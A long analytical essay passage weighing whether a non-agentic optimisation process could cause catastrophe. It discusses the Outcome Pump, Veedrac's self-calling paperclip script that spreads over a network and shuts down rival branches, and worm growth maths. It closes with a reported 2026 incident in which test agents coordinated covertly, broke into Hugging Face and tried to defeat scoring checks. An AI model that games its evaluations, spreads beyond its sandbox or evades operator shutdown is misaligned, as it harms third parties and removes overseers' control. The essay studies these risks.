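| Language model answering one question | Very broad | Whatever the question asks for | Some, within the answer | None after the answer | None |
| The same model in a loop | Very broad | Whatever the operator typed | Yes | Yes, after each result | As long as the loop runs |

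Systems can have some of these parts and lack others, and the missing parts don't always limit what they do. Natural selection produced eyes and wings with no foresight. A worm is barely an agent, but it can infect computers worldwide because it copies itself and can keep spreading even if most copies fail. If its only method of attack fails on 99% of a million machines, it still takes over 10,000. The language model has by far the richest world model in the table, but it stops as soon as it has answered. Putting it in a loop adds adaptation, persistence and much more planning without changing the model.

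### A machine that only selects

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that has only a score and a way of selecting outcomes. It contains a time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. In the story, your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in after her because you are in a wheelchair. The pump doesn't understand English, so you hold up a photograph for its scanners to identify her and set the score to her distance from the centre of the building. The farther away she gets, the less likely the pump is to reset time. You press Enter, the gas main explodes, and the blast throws her body high into the air.

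The pump reweights probabilities. If an outcome normally has probability *P*, and the pump resets time with probability *r* when that outcome occurs, then the outcome's new probability is proportional to *P* × (1 − *r*). The invented figures below show how this affects a rescue.

| Outcome | Probability without the pump | Chance of avoiding a reset | Probability with the pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays inside | 89.9% | 1 in a billion | Under 0.01% |
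| A rescuer carries her out | 10% | 1 in a million | About 1% |
| An explosion throws her far away | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | About 99% |

Using the pump has made the rescue a tenth as likely as it would have been otherwise. The explosion started out as the least likely outcome, but it scores so well on distance that it is now the most likely.

You could tell the pump not to blow up the building, but in Yudkowsky's story your mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He argues that you would always need another patch, because a safe score would have to include everything you care about: her life, her health, her state of mind, the life of the firefighter. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note explaining that he was arguing only that human values are complicated and take a lot of information to specify. Readers had often taken him to mean that an AI would fail to understand those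 values.

The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Pressing it almost always resets time, which is supposed to rule out any future that upsets you. As you reach for the button, a burning beam falls and kills you. The button goes unpressed in this future, so it passes the test just as well as one in which you are happy. The pump may look as if it defended itself, but it has no representation of you.

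This supports Max H up to a point. Strong selection on a bad score can kill people, and can even produce what looks like resistance to being stopped, without the machine having any motives. But the pump relies on a time machine, which tries out real futures without having to predict them. A physical system would have to predict futures, which takes a world model, and then act to bring one about. So a working version would need most of the parts of an agent that Yudkowsky left out.

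Strong optimisation becomes a problem when the search covers a wide range of actions in the world. A program that searches only for the strongest way to fold a cardboard box will produce a strong box, however long it runs. People depend on the air, the food supply, the payments system and many other things staying within narrow limits. A score that measures one of these things, or something else entirely, doesn't include the rest. If the highest-scoring outcome is very unlike anything that would normally happen, reaching it will probably push some of them outside those limits.

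### A text predictor and a request for paperclips

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), Veedrac replaces the time machine with a language model. In the story, a developer who has read the arguments about AI risk builds a model that seems to avoid the dangers they describe. The model has very good intuition but no desires. It has no memory between calls, and each call gives it the equivalent of about ten seconds of human thought. It has no information about the date or who is using it.

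The developer asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends two websites. When the developer asks for a better way, the model answers with a short script. The script calls the model to list ideas for getting paperclips, calls it again to write a program for each idea, and runs every program.

Veedrac argues that the model needs no motive to write this script. It has learned that language models can turn simple ideas into code, and a script that tries many ideas at once is a good answer to the question. The prompt doesn't include the command the developer uses to run the model, so the model makes up a plausible one for the script to call it with.

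In the main version of the story, the developer reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the developer had run it. The script might crash. It might send thousands of emails or order paperclips a dozen times, which would be little more than annoying. Or it might escalate, in roughly these steps.

1. One call to the model produces the observation that the programs are badly coordinated, and suggests measuring the time left and passing that information on.
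2. The next call can't change the script that is already running, so it writes a new version of the whole thing with the improvement built in.
3. The new version spreads to other machines on the local network, using a command that it finds in the developer's history.
4. Thousands of programs run at once, many of them doing the same work. One branch starts to store results in a database and becomes much better organised than the others.
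5. That branch shuts the others down, after saving copies of their code.

No step requires the underlying model to have goals or get smarter. All of the improvement happens in the programs around it, where better-organised programs displace the rest. Veedrac compares this to human history. People developed nuclear physics and genetics while pursuing other things, not as part of a plan to wipe themselves out, and gained the dangerous knowledge along the way. The title means that the danger comes from being extremely good at finding answers that work, and that an agent is one of those answers.

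The steps require a lot of competence, though, and the later ones require more. Writing the first script is easy by today's standards. It is much harder for a system that thinks for ten seconds at a time to infer from a fragment of text that it is one part of a larger program, and then to rewrite that program correctly. One mistake can make the whole program fail. The script in the post contains such a mistake, whether or not Veedrac intended it. It misspells one of its own variables, so each request for code would be sent without the idea. AutoGPT, which worked on much the same principle a year later, mostly repeated itself without making progress. Still, the beginning of the story looks more plausible now that GPT-6 Astra can write its own tools for each new game it plays.

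Veedrac also describes the developer's attempts to make the model safer. When the developer forbids the model to call itself, it suggests calling a different model. If it is only allowed to advise people on running a paperclip factory, it helps them invent self-replicating nanotechnology. The developer controls the nanotechnology, but the wrong instructions could make it kill everybody, so the developer turns it off and abandons the factory. A model would have to be far better than humans at science to invent this nanotechnology, so the example can't support Max H's claim that a less intelligent program would be enough.

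### Tool AI and agent AI

Veedrac was arguing against an old proposal to make AI safe by building systems that answer questions and leave the acting to people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called this "tool AI" in the early 2010s and used Google Maps as his example. A tool calculates which action would score best and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Google Maps has no reason to trick drivers into taking a particular route, and drivers who dislike the route can ask for another.

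In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools of this kind will lose out to agents, partly because agents are faster. If a human check takes up half the time of a trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only make the whole process twice as fast. The pressure to remove the human also grows as the machine improves. Suppose the software and the person each take a minute. When the software becomes ten times faster, the person accounts for 60 of the remaining 66 seconds. Eventually, the person may also stop adding much. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, Gwern says that from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

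Gwern's second argument is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to think, and when to look something up will learn more from the same resources than one that takes whatever it is given. An agent can also do anything a tool can, since it can just answer the question, so it should never do worse, provided it can learn when acting doesn't help.

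Even a pure tool has effects through the people who use it. Gwern describes drivers as "appendages" of the route planner and mentions Braess's paradox, in which a new shortcut makes everybody's journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel between two towns by two routes, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every 100 cars on it. The drivers split evenly, so everyone's journey takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app finds a lane joining the two narrow roads, which takes almost no time to drive. The first driver to use both narrow roads gets there in about 40 minutes, so the app recommends that way to everyone. With all 4,000 cars on both narrow roads, the journey takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to a wide road would take 85, so the app's recommendation is still correct for each driver, even though together the recommendations have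 made everyone's journey 15 minutes longer.

*Tools want to become agents* reaches Gwern's conclusion with a shorter argument. If somebody asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources, those resources include the tool itself. The best plan may well be to let the tool act, as in Veedrac's script.

Others think most of the work can stay with tools. Eric Drexler has proposed that very advanced AI could be many services, each built for a particular task, rather than one general agent. He doesn't claim that this removes the danger from agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI", non-agentic by design, that would help with research and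 could act as a guardrail against the agents that other people build.

Even if people build agents, tools could still do most of the thinking. Training a very large model to make predictions from fixed data has been an effective way to produce intelligence, and a small program can then direct the model from outside. This seems to describe the early scaffolds accurately, and it is close to what Max H had in mind, but it has become less accurate as developers have started to train models specifically to act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such training makes models more driven as well as more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

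Gwern was right, at least on the commercial question. OpenClaw's users gave it access to their files and accounts because they wanted it to do things for them. Max H would therefore have a hard time showing that people will stick to tools. Max H's argument doesn't require this, but the way people use OpenClaw makes the word "non-agentic" harder to defend.

### The objection that anything this powerful is an agent

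One objection to Max H's non-agentic process is that it will either get stuck or turn out to be an agent. A program doing serious damage will run into obstacles. Passwords expire, money runs out, engineers fix the flaw that let it in, and people try to switch it off. A fixed list of instructions fails at the first obstacle its author didn't foresee. To get past obstacles in general, a program has to detect that something has changed, predict which alternatives would work, and choose one that still leads to the same result. A program that does all this has a world model and a goal, and it plans and adapts, which is what people mean by an agent. It would have to be more of an agent to cause a bigger catastrophe or overcome stronger resistance.

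One critic, commenting on Veedrac's post, rejected the suggestion that agency and optimisation power are independent. The critic argued that carrying out a plan takes thought at every step, so nobody can do all the thinking in advance and leave only the execution to an agent. The critic also found the post more like a story than an argument. Veedrac replied that the actions in the story do come one step at a time, and that being able to produce a good next action is different from being the thing that carries it out.

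Veedrac is right about the model, since a chess engine that prints its moves on a screen plays as well as one with a robot arm. But the distinction disappears once a script carries out each action and reports the result to the model, because the two together can do everything the critic describes. Veedrac more or less accepts this, counting even the first short script in the post as an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. Veedrac adds that the larger structure would probably become an agent if it were smart enough to threaten humanity's existence. Veedrac also expects any model that kills people to do it through agents, whatever kind of model it was at first.

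The objection applies even more directly to Max H's central scenario, a tree search over a real-world model. This system fits every column of the table, because it has a world model and a score, it plans, it acts through its tools, it takes account of the results before planning again, and the programmer keeps letting it run for longer. Max H even calls humans "another example of agents that become more powerful with tools", and the first example can only be the language models with tools that Max H had just described.

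### Where else the agency could come from

One reply is that agency can belong to the assembled system without belonging to the model. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) similarly defines an agentic system by the interaction between people, AI agents and their surroundings. A laboratory could test a model by itself, find nothing that looks like an agent, and release it to people who can turn it into one with a few lines of code. A promise to build only non-agentic models would not prevent that. However, this reply does not defend Max H's claim that the system as a whole might not be agentic.

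People can also supply the planning. Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that make their own plans and understand what power would do for them. But a system could be extremely good at carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating public opinion and still rely on its operators to decide what to attack, when to hide, and how to respond to a setback. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, relied entirely on its makers' strategy. The makers, widely believed to be the United States and Israel, spent years planning the operation.

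The agency still exists, but it moves from the machine to the people, which changes what can go wrong and how to prevent it. People have to communicate with one another and move money, which leaves evidence for investigators, and one person can direct only so many systems. But the danger could arrive earlier, because nobody has to wait for machines that can think strategically.

Most examples of this involve somebody who means to do harm, whereas Max H's operator is only careless. A closer fit would be an operator who steers the program without realising where it is heading. When a useful program stalls because its budget has run out, the operator pays for more. An administrator grants any permission it lacks, and an engineer restarts it when it crashes. Each of them has a good reason to remove the obstacle. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*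 describes a broader class of processes that tend to play out in the same way whoever carries out each step, such as a group of people walking to a restaurant. But people stop helping once they realise that something is badly wrong, so this version can explain how the program acquires a lot of access, but not how it keeps going after it starts to do obvious damage.

Finally, some harms need very little steering because they spread by themselves once started. A worm doesn't have to evade containment if it reaches most of its targets before anyone tries to contain it. The objection has much less force in such cases, because it assumes that the program must overcome opposition, and a fast enough failure may be over before there is any. But the program then depends on the world already being fragile in the right place, and its own intelligence contributes less to the disaster.

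None of these replies shows that a process could steer the world through determined opposition without being an agent. They are compatible with a more modest reading of the third premise, in which "non-agentic" means that the program has no hidden or independent goals. It pursues what the operator typed, or a clumsy version of it. It may plan, adapt and persist, and so be an agent by most of the definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collected, without hiding any objective from its makers. A developer who looked only for deception would find none.

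This reading is enough for much of Max H's argument, but it doesn't guarantee that Ctrl+C will work. A tree search whose world model is too crude to include the operator ignores the possibility of being stopped, so the operator can shut it down like any other program. But if the model is good enough to predict that the operator will intervene, branches where that happens will usually score badly because the task remains unfinished. The search will then prefer branches in which the operator is late, distracted or locked out, for the same reason that the Outcome Pump dropped a beam on its user. Power-seeking therefore becomes harder to rule out as the program gets better at predicting the world.

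## How a runaway process could cause large-scale harm

Max H gives no mechanism for the fifth premise, that a runaway program does catastrophic harm. But ordinary programs have gone wrong for decades, and a few have caused trouble worldwide. These failures show how a small fault can spread and what has stopped such faults from spreading further.

### What makes a fault spread

Most faults stay local. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examine how a fault could become a global disaster. Other systems must depend on the part that failed, the disruption must spread through those connections, and the barriers that usually contain it must fail. What depends on each connection matters more than the number of connections, so a small fault in a critical service can do more harm than a large one in an isolated system.

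Five properties make a fault more dangerous. One is speed, since a program can act thousands of times before a person has finished reading the first error message. Another is self-copying, because every new copy can make more copies. A third is shared software, since a fault in a program that millions of machines run may hit all of them at once. The fourth is access to something hazardous, such as a payment system, a power grid or a laboratory, which determines how much harm each faulty system can do. The last is irreversibility, since stopping the program doesn't undo harm such as a death.

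As a rough guide:

lasting harm = number of systems affected × harm done through each × share that nobody can repair

Speed, copying and shared components raise the first number, hazardous access raises the second, and irreversibility raises the third. For a prank that puts a rude message on ten million screens, only the first number is high. A fault in the software that controls one large dam could kill thousands of people without spreading.

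### Growth, detection and the supply of targets

Suppose a program copies itself from machine to machine, and the number of copies doubles every six hours. Each initial copy becomes 16 after a day, about 4,000 after three days, and about 270 million after a week, unless the program runs out of targets.

It always does run out eventually. If there are *K* vulnerable machines and the program starts on one of them, a standard formula for the number of copies after *t* hours is:

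copies = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1) × 2^(−*t*/6))

This is close to pure doubling at first. Growth slows as more of the machines that the program tries already have a copy.

| Time before anyone stops it | No limit on targets | 1 million targets | 10,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 3 days | 4,096 | About 4,080 | About 2,900 |
| 5 days | About 1 million | About 512,000 | About 9,900 |
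| 7 days | About 270 million | About 996,000 | About 10,000 |

With a million targets, stopping the program after three days instead of five prevents more than 99% of the infections. With 10,000 targets, letting it run from day five to day seven adds hardly any infections, because few machines are left to infect. Having few targets therefore limits the harm even if nobody notices the program, but when there are many, the harm depends almost entirely on how quickly somebody stops it.

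Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a danger, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene. If defenders detect the program when it has about 1,000 copies, two and a half days have already passed. If targets are plentiful, the number of copies then grows 16-fold each day, reaching about 260,000 if the remaining steps take two days.

Defenders can make a large difference without finding every copy. Suppose the program tries machines at random, and owners fix the flaw it exploits on half of them before it starts. Half its attempts then fail, and doubling takes about twelve hours instead of six. After a week there are about 16,000 copies rather than 270 million.

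Six hours is an invented figure, and real programs have spread much faster. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first, and the worm reached most of its roughly 75,000 targets within ten minutes. Nobody could have organised a response in that time. Slammer slowed down because it clogged the network connections it needed to spread, and because few vulnerable machines were left.

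### Four failures without an agent

The four best-known precedents involve much simpler programs than the one in Max H's story. None had a world model or made plans, and they would count as agents only under the loosest definitions.

| | Cause | Size | Duration | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, November 1988 | A self-copying program that reinfected machines too often | Perhaps 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet | A few days | Programmers analysed it and circulated fixes |
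| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | A very large automated sale in a nervous market | US share indices fell a further 5–6% | Minutes, or about half an hour with the recovery | A five-second automatic pause in trading |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | New code that set off a defective old function | More than 4 million orders and a loss of over $460 million | 45 minutes | Staff shut down the faulty system |
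| CrowdStrike update, 19 July 2024 | A faulty update to security software | More than 8 million Windows machines | 78 minutes live, and about ten days to recover | CrowdStrike withdrew the update, and owners repaired their machines |

Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, wrote the worm to spread quietly. It checked each machine for an existing copy, but one time in seven it ignored the result, in case administrators were faking a copy to keep it out. This was far too often, and copies piled up on the same machines until they could do nothing else. The usual figure of 6,000 infected machines is a rough guess. On the first night, a friend of Morris sent out instructions for stopping the worm, but they arrived too late to help because the worm had disrupted the network that carried them. Sienicki and Sienicki call it feedback when a failure interferes with the response to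 it.

Feedback also drove the flash crash. The chairman of the SEC, the US stock market regulator, later testified that share prices had been falling all day amid worries about Greece and the British election. An investment firm, which TraderPlanet identifies as Waddell & Reed, set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast traders bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the program sell faster.

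By 2:45 p.m. the selling program had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones' *What Caused Flash Crash* (2010). The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers then automatically stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Some of the selling pressure eased, buyers returned, and prices steadied when trading resumed. The report found no market manipulation. But a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders that US prosecutors said had contributed to the crash, so the program was probably not the only cause.

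Knight Capital, a company that handled share orders, had no automatic stop of this kind. In 2005 it moved some code in its order-routing system and broke an old function that nobody was meant to use. In 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, which activated the old function. The SEC (2013) found that the system could no longer detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending more orders. It sent over 4 million while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and the company lost about $10 million a minute on average.

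Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that identified an error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the staff couldn't find the cause of the error. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the servers where it was working properly, which made the problem worse. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that the company's risk monitor had no connection to its order system, so breaching Knight's financial limits did not stop the orders. Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* reports that investors rescued the firm, which later merged with a rival.

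The CrowdStrike fault reached far more organisations because they all used the same product. According to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*, CrowdStrike's security program, Falcon, runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so a fault in it can crash the whole machine. The update referred to 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20, so Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing value.

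CrowdStrike withdrew the update after just over 75 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. This protected machines that had not yet received it but did not fix those that had already crashed, many of which people had to repair by hand. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by 29 July the number of Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update.

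These cases confirm part of Max H's premise. Very simple programs have accidentally caused wide disruption in organisations that employed experts and had a lot to lose. But the damage was mostly lost money and working time, and three of the four programs ran for less than two hours. The most widespread one grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, though most of the world carried on much as usual.

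### From a design to a physical object

A 2022 experiment in drug discovery came closer to something that could kill large numbers of people. Researchers took a generative model that proposes new medicines and normally avoids molecules it predicts to be toxic, and they reversed that objective. In under six hours, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted would be toxic. The researchers made none of them and published the result as a warning.

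*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, interprets the experiment narrowly, as showing how easily somebody could redirect the search and how many candidates it would produce. The experiment did not show that the candidates were toxic, because nobody had tested any of them. Some may well have been harmless, since a search like this tends to favour molecules that the model wrongly predicts to be toxic.

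The model was an optimisation process without goals of its own, and changing the direction of its search took very little work. That supports Max H's claim that agency isn't necessary for danger. But the researchers reversed the objective deliberately, whereas Max H's programmer means no harm. A reversal can also happen by accident. OpenAI researchers reported in 2019 that a coding mistake had switched the sign of the reward for a language model they were training. The model learned to produce the sexually explicit text they had meant to discourage. They were asleep during the training and noticed only when it had finished.

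Neither bad text nor a list of molecules harms anyone while it stays on a laboratory's computer. To make a dangerous substance, a person needs the materials, the right equipment, and practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions. Each requirement gives suppliers and governments a chance to intervene. A process that could only generate designs could not make the substances itself, however many designs it produced.

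### Which limits a more capable process could weaken

Automatic stops are among the strongest limits, because they can act as fast as the program they stop and don't depend on its cooperation. When the exchange paused trading for five seconds, even a cleverer trading program would have had to wait. But an automatic stop reacts only to what its designers decided to measure. After the flash crash, the chairman of the SEC described plans to pause trading in any stock whose price moved too far. Such a rule wouldn't stop a program that did moderate damage in many places at once and stayed below the threshold in each.

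An off switch is less reliable. Knight's staff could shut down their order system because it was their own. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a shutdown works only if somebody recognises the danger in time, the dangerous activity is on machines they can reach, and stopping it does not create a worse hazard. A program that has copied itself onto other people's computers fails the second condition. The third becomes harder to meet as people come to rely on a program. If a hospital or power company has no other way to do the work, its managers may hesitate to switch the program off even when they know it is faulty.

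The supply of targets is probably the limit that greater capability would weaken most. The Morris worm used a handful of known weaknesses and couldn't look for others once administrators had fixed them. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage* notes that computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected, because they didn't use the faulty file. A program that could find new flaws in different kinds of software would have many more potential targets, and it could continue after defenders closed its first way in. OpenAI's agents demonstrated this ability in July 2026, when they found their way into Hugging Face's systems.

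Backups also limited the harm by making it temporary. The machines that CrowdStrike crashed still had their data. In 2017 the NotPetya worm, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, made the data on infected computers unrecoverable. It spread far beyond Ukraine, its apparent target, and the White House estimated the damage at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk lost nearly every copy of the records it needed to rebuild its network. One survived in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline. A capable program with an administrator's passwords could delete any backup it could reach, but not one on a disconnected disk.

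Turning a design into a physical product is harder for software to do on its own. A program with access to money could place orders and hire people to do the practical work, but it would then depend on suppliers and workers who could become suspicious. With automated laboratories and factories, it would need fewer of those people.

### The case that society would cope

Many people doubt that a malfunctioning program could get past all these limits. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. On this view, the fifth premise is false because no careless programmer will be able to connect an unreliable program to anything important enough to cause large-scale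 harm.

Part of the argument is that organisations adopt new technology slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

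Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They think an agent that single-mindedly maximises one score in the real world would usually be more useless than dangerous.

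For the failures that do occur, they propose resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them, and cite the trading curbs that followed the flash crash. Their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds the example of computer worms, which once caused billions of dollars of damage. People responded by fixing flaws more quickly, building safer browsers and operating systems, testing software automatically and paying outsiders to report weaknesses, without having to restrict access to computers. The same defences work whether an attack comes from a person or a program.

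The objection is strongest when people actively resist. To do global harm, a process would have to keep going while governments, companies and millions of administrators tried to stop it. They could disconnect networks, block accounts, repair flaws and cut off electricity, and each attempt would teach them more about the process. A program with a fixed method would be at a severe disadvantage, because a fix that worked on one machine would work on every similar machine. Even slowing the process would help a great deal, because it grows by doubling. None of the four precedents survived more than a few days of determined opposition, and a process that could keep adapting for weeks would be hard to describe as anything but an agent.

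Slow adoption is a weaker protection than resistance. The hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when its faults were discovered, and OpenClaw's users gave it access to their accounts without waiting for proof that it was reliable. A program that spreads by itself doesn't need anyone to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede a version of this point in the follow-up, writing that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. The same is true of a worm that escapes by accident. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further. It disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly at all, and rejects the claim that controlling AI systems is sufficient without aligning them.

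Resilience also takes money and organisation, and it often comes after the first disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that early worms briefly gave attackers an overwhelming advantage, and that teenagers could bring down major websites. They don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended. They call the US government's record on resilience "underwhelming". In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan is more hopeful about preparation for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track."

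### When several defences fail together

Engineers use failure-mode analysis to trace how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. Sienicki and Sienicki apply a loose version of it to AI disasters, asking at each stage what would carry the harm further and why the available defences might not stop it. Their analysis is a useful test of the resilience argument, which depends on having many defences at once.

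Counting defences can be misleading if they rely on the same things. Suppose an organisation has five safeguards, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all five fail together only one time in 100,000. But if all five need the same communications network, and that network is down 1% of the time, they fail together at least 1% of the time, which is about a thousand times as often. An outage that also stops engineers from calling one another or logging in to make repairs could disable defences that seem separate.

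Infrastructure has many of these connections. Electricity supports communications, communications support transport and emergency services, and transport brings food to shops and fuel to generators. Sienicki and Sienicki cite models from 2010 in which linked networks collapse more easily than each would alone. They also caution that a model's result is little evidence about a real power grid until somebody has checked its actual dependencies. Operators may have alternative suppliers or manual procedures that the model leaves out.

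A society could also respond badly despite having all the equipment and expertise it needs. Engineers need reliable information, someone needs the authority to disconnect a service, and organisations have to agree on what to do first. A process that made official messages unreliable might therefore slow the response to damage elsewhere, even if it had no strategy and only flooded every channel with text.

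This answers the resilience objection only in part. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities and test no actual system, so their analysis can't show that society's defences would fail. But it does identify circumstances in which resistance would be much weaker than usual, above all when a fault affects the systems that people would use to fight it. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that restricting powerful AI to a few developers would create shared weaknesses, because many applications would depend on the same models. They compare this with the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

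### Large-scale harm and extinction

Large-scale harm doesn't require a superintelligence. If the CrowdStrike update had erased disks instead of crashing Windows, it could have destroyed the data on more than eight million machines, including those in hospitals, banks and airlines, before the company withdrew it. Bugs that crash a computer are far more common than bugs that erase its data, but NotPetya shows how much damage mass erasure can do.

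Even that might fall short of a catastrophe. For very large numbers of people to die, services such as electricity, clean water or food distribution would probably have to stay down for weeks, across an area too large for its neighbours to help. This is easier to imagine with a more capable program, which could find new targets and damage backups. The precedents make it reasonable to accept Max H's weaker claim that such a disaster is possible. But every comparable failure so far has ended well short of one, so the precedents don't support the claim that a runaway program *will* cause it.

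Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a disaster could kill billions and still leave survivors, so an argument for extinction needs a further mechanism that reaches everyone. People live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. A program that spreads through computers is limited by the number of computers, so to cause extinction it would have to set off something physical that could kill people wherever they were. It would face all the practical obstacles to turning a design into a product.

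A runaway process is also likely to damage what it runs on. Within minutes, the Slammer worm clogged the connections it used to spread. A program that brought down power grids would cut off its own electricity, and one that ruined the economy would lose the people who repair its machines. To continue until nobody was left, a program would have to protect its power supply and equipment while everything around them collapsed, which is unlikely if it has no plan for its own survival.

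Sienicki and Sienicki separate the two questions by multiplying the chance of a large disaster by the chance that humanity then fails to avoid extinction or another permanent loss. The product is the chance of an existential catastrophe by that route. If the first chance were 10% and the second 1%, the result would be 0.1%. These figures are only an illustration, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either. Worms, market crashes and faulty updates are evidence about the first chance but provide almost no evidence about the second. Max H's argument also depends on the second if the earlier disaster is to end humanity before a superintelligence can.

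## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

The closest real-world test of Max H's argument so far came in July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents to test their hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to realise what they had done. Unlike the worms and trading programs of earlier decades, which followed fixed methods, these agents could make plans and revise them.

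### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent has to use one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI used only internally. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never planned to release it. Both models ran with reduced safeguards because OpenAI wanted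 to measure their full abilities.

From 7 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Many had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that the specified weakness is no use in 30–40% of the target programs, and 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. Some discovered that they could leave each other messages in shared software, and one asked for help that way.

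Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting on this improvised message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

The agents got into Hugging Face using login details accidentally left exposed online and previously unknown security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from controlling one machine to having high-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. They ran their own code on 41 servers, obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also used accounts on four other companies' services. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that the agents had tampered with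 its public models and datasets.

Most of the attack seems to have ended by accident. At about 1:30 a.m. (UTC) on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process killed them, but could not identify it. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. OpenAI did not stop the test until a week later, by which time other agents had taken control of part of its research network.

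### What the agents were after

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions and concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also names looking up solutions online as a primary cause.

METR read the agents' messages and written reasoning and found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scoring worked, so that they could get round it. They had no need to steal flags, because within hours of finding one another the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the academic paper on ExploitGym, which describes a second check on whether an agent used the specified weakness, and they expected to fail that check.

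METR had better evidence about motives than Hugging Face, which could see what the agents did on its servers but not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI's own account also supports METR on the main point, since it reports that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right flag. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test lacked the second check and any of these agents could have passed by submitting its flag.

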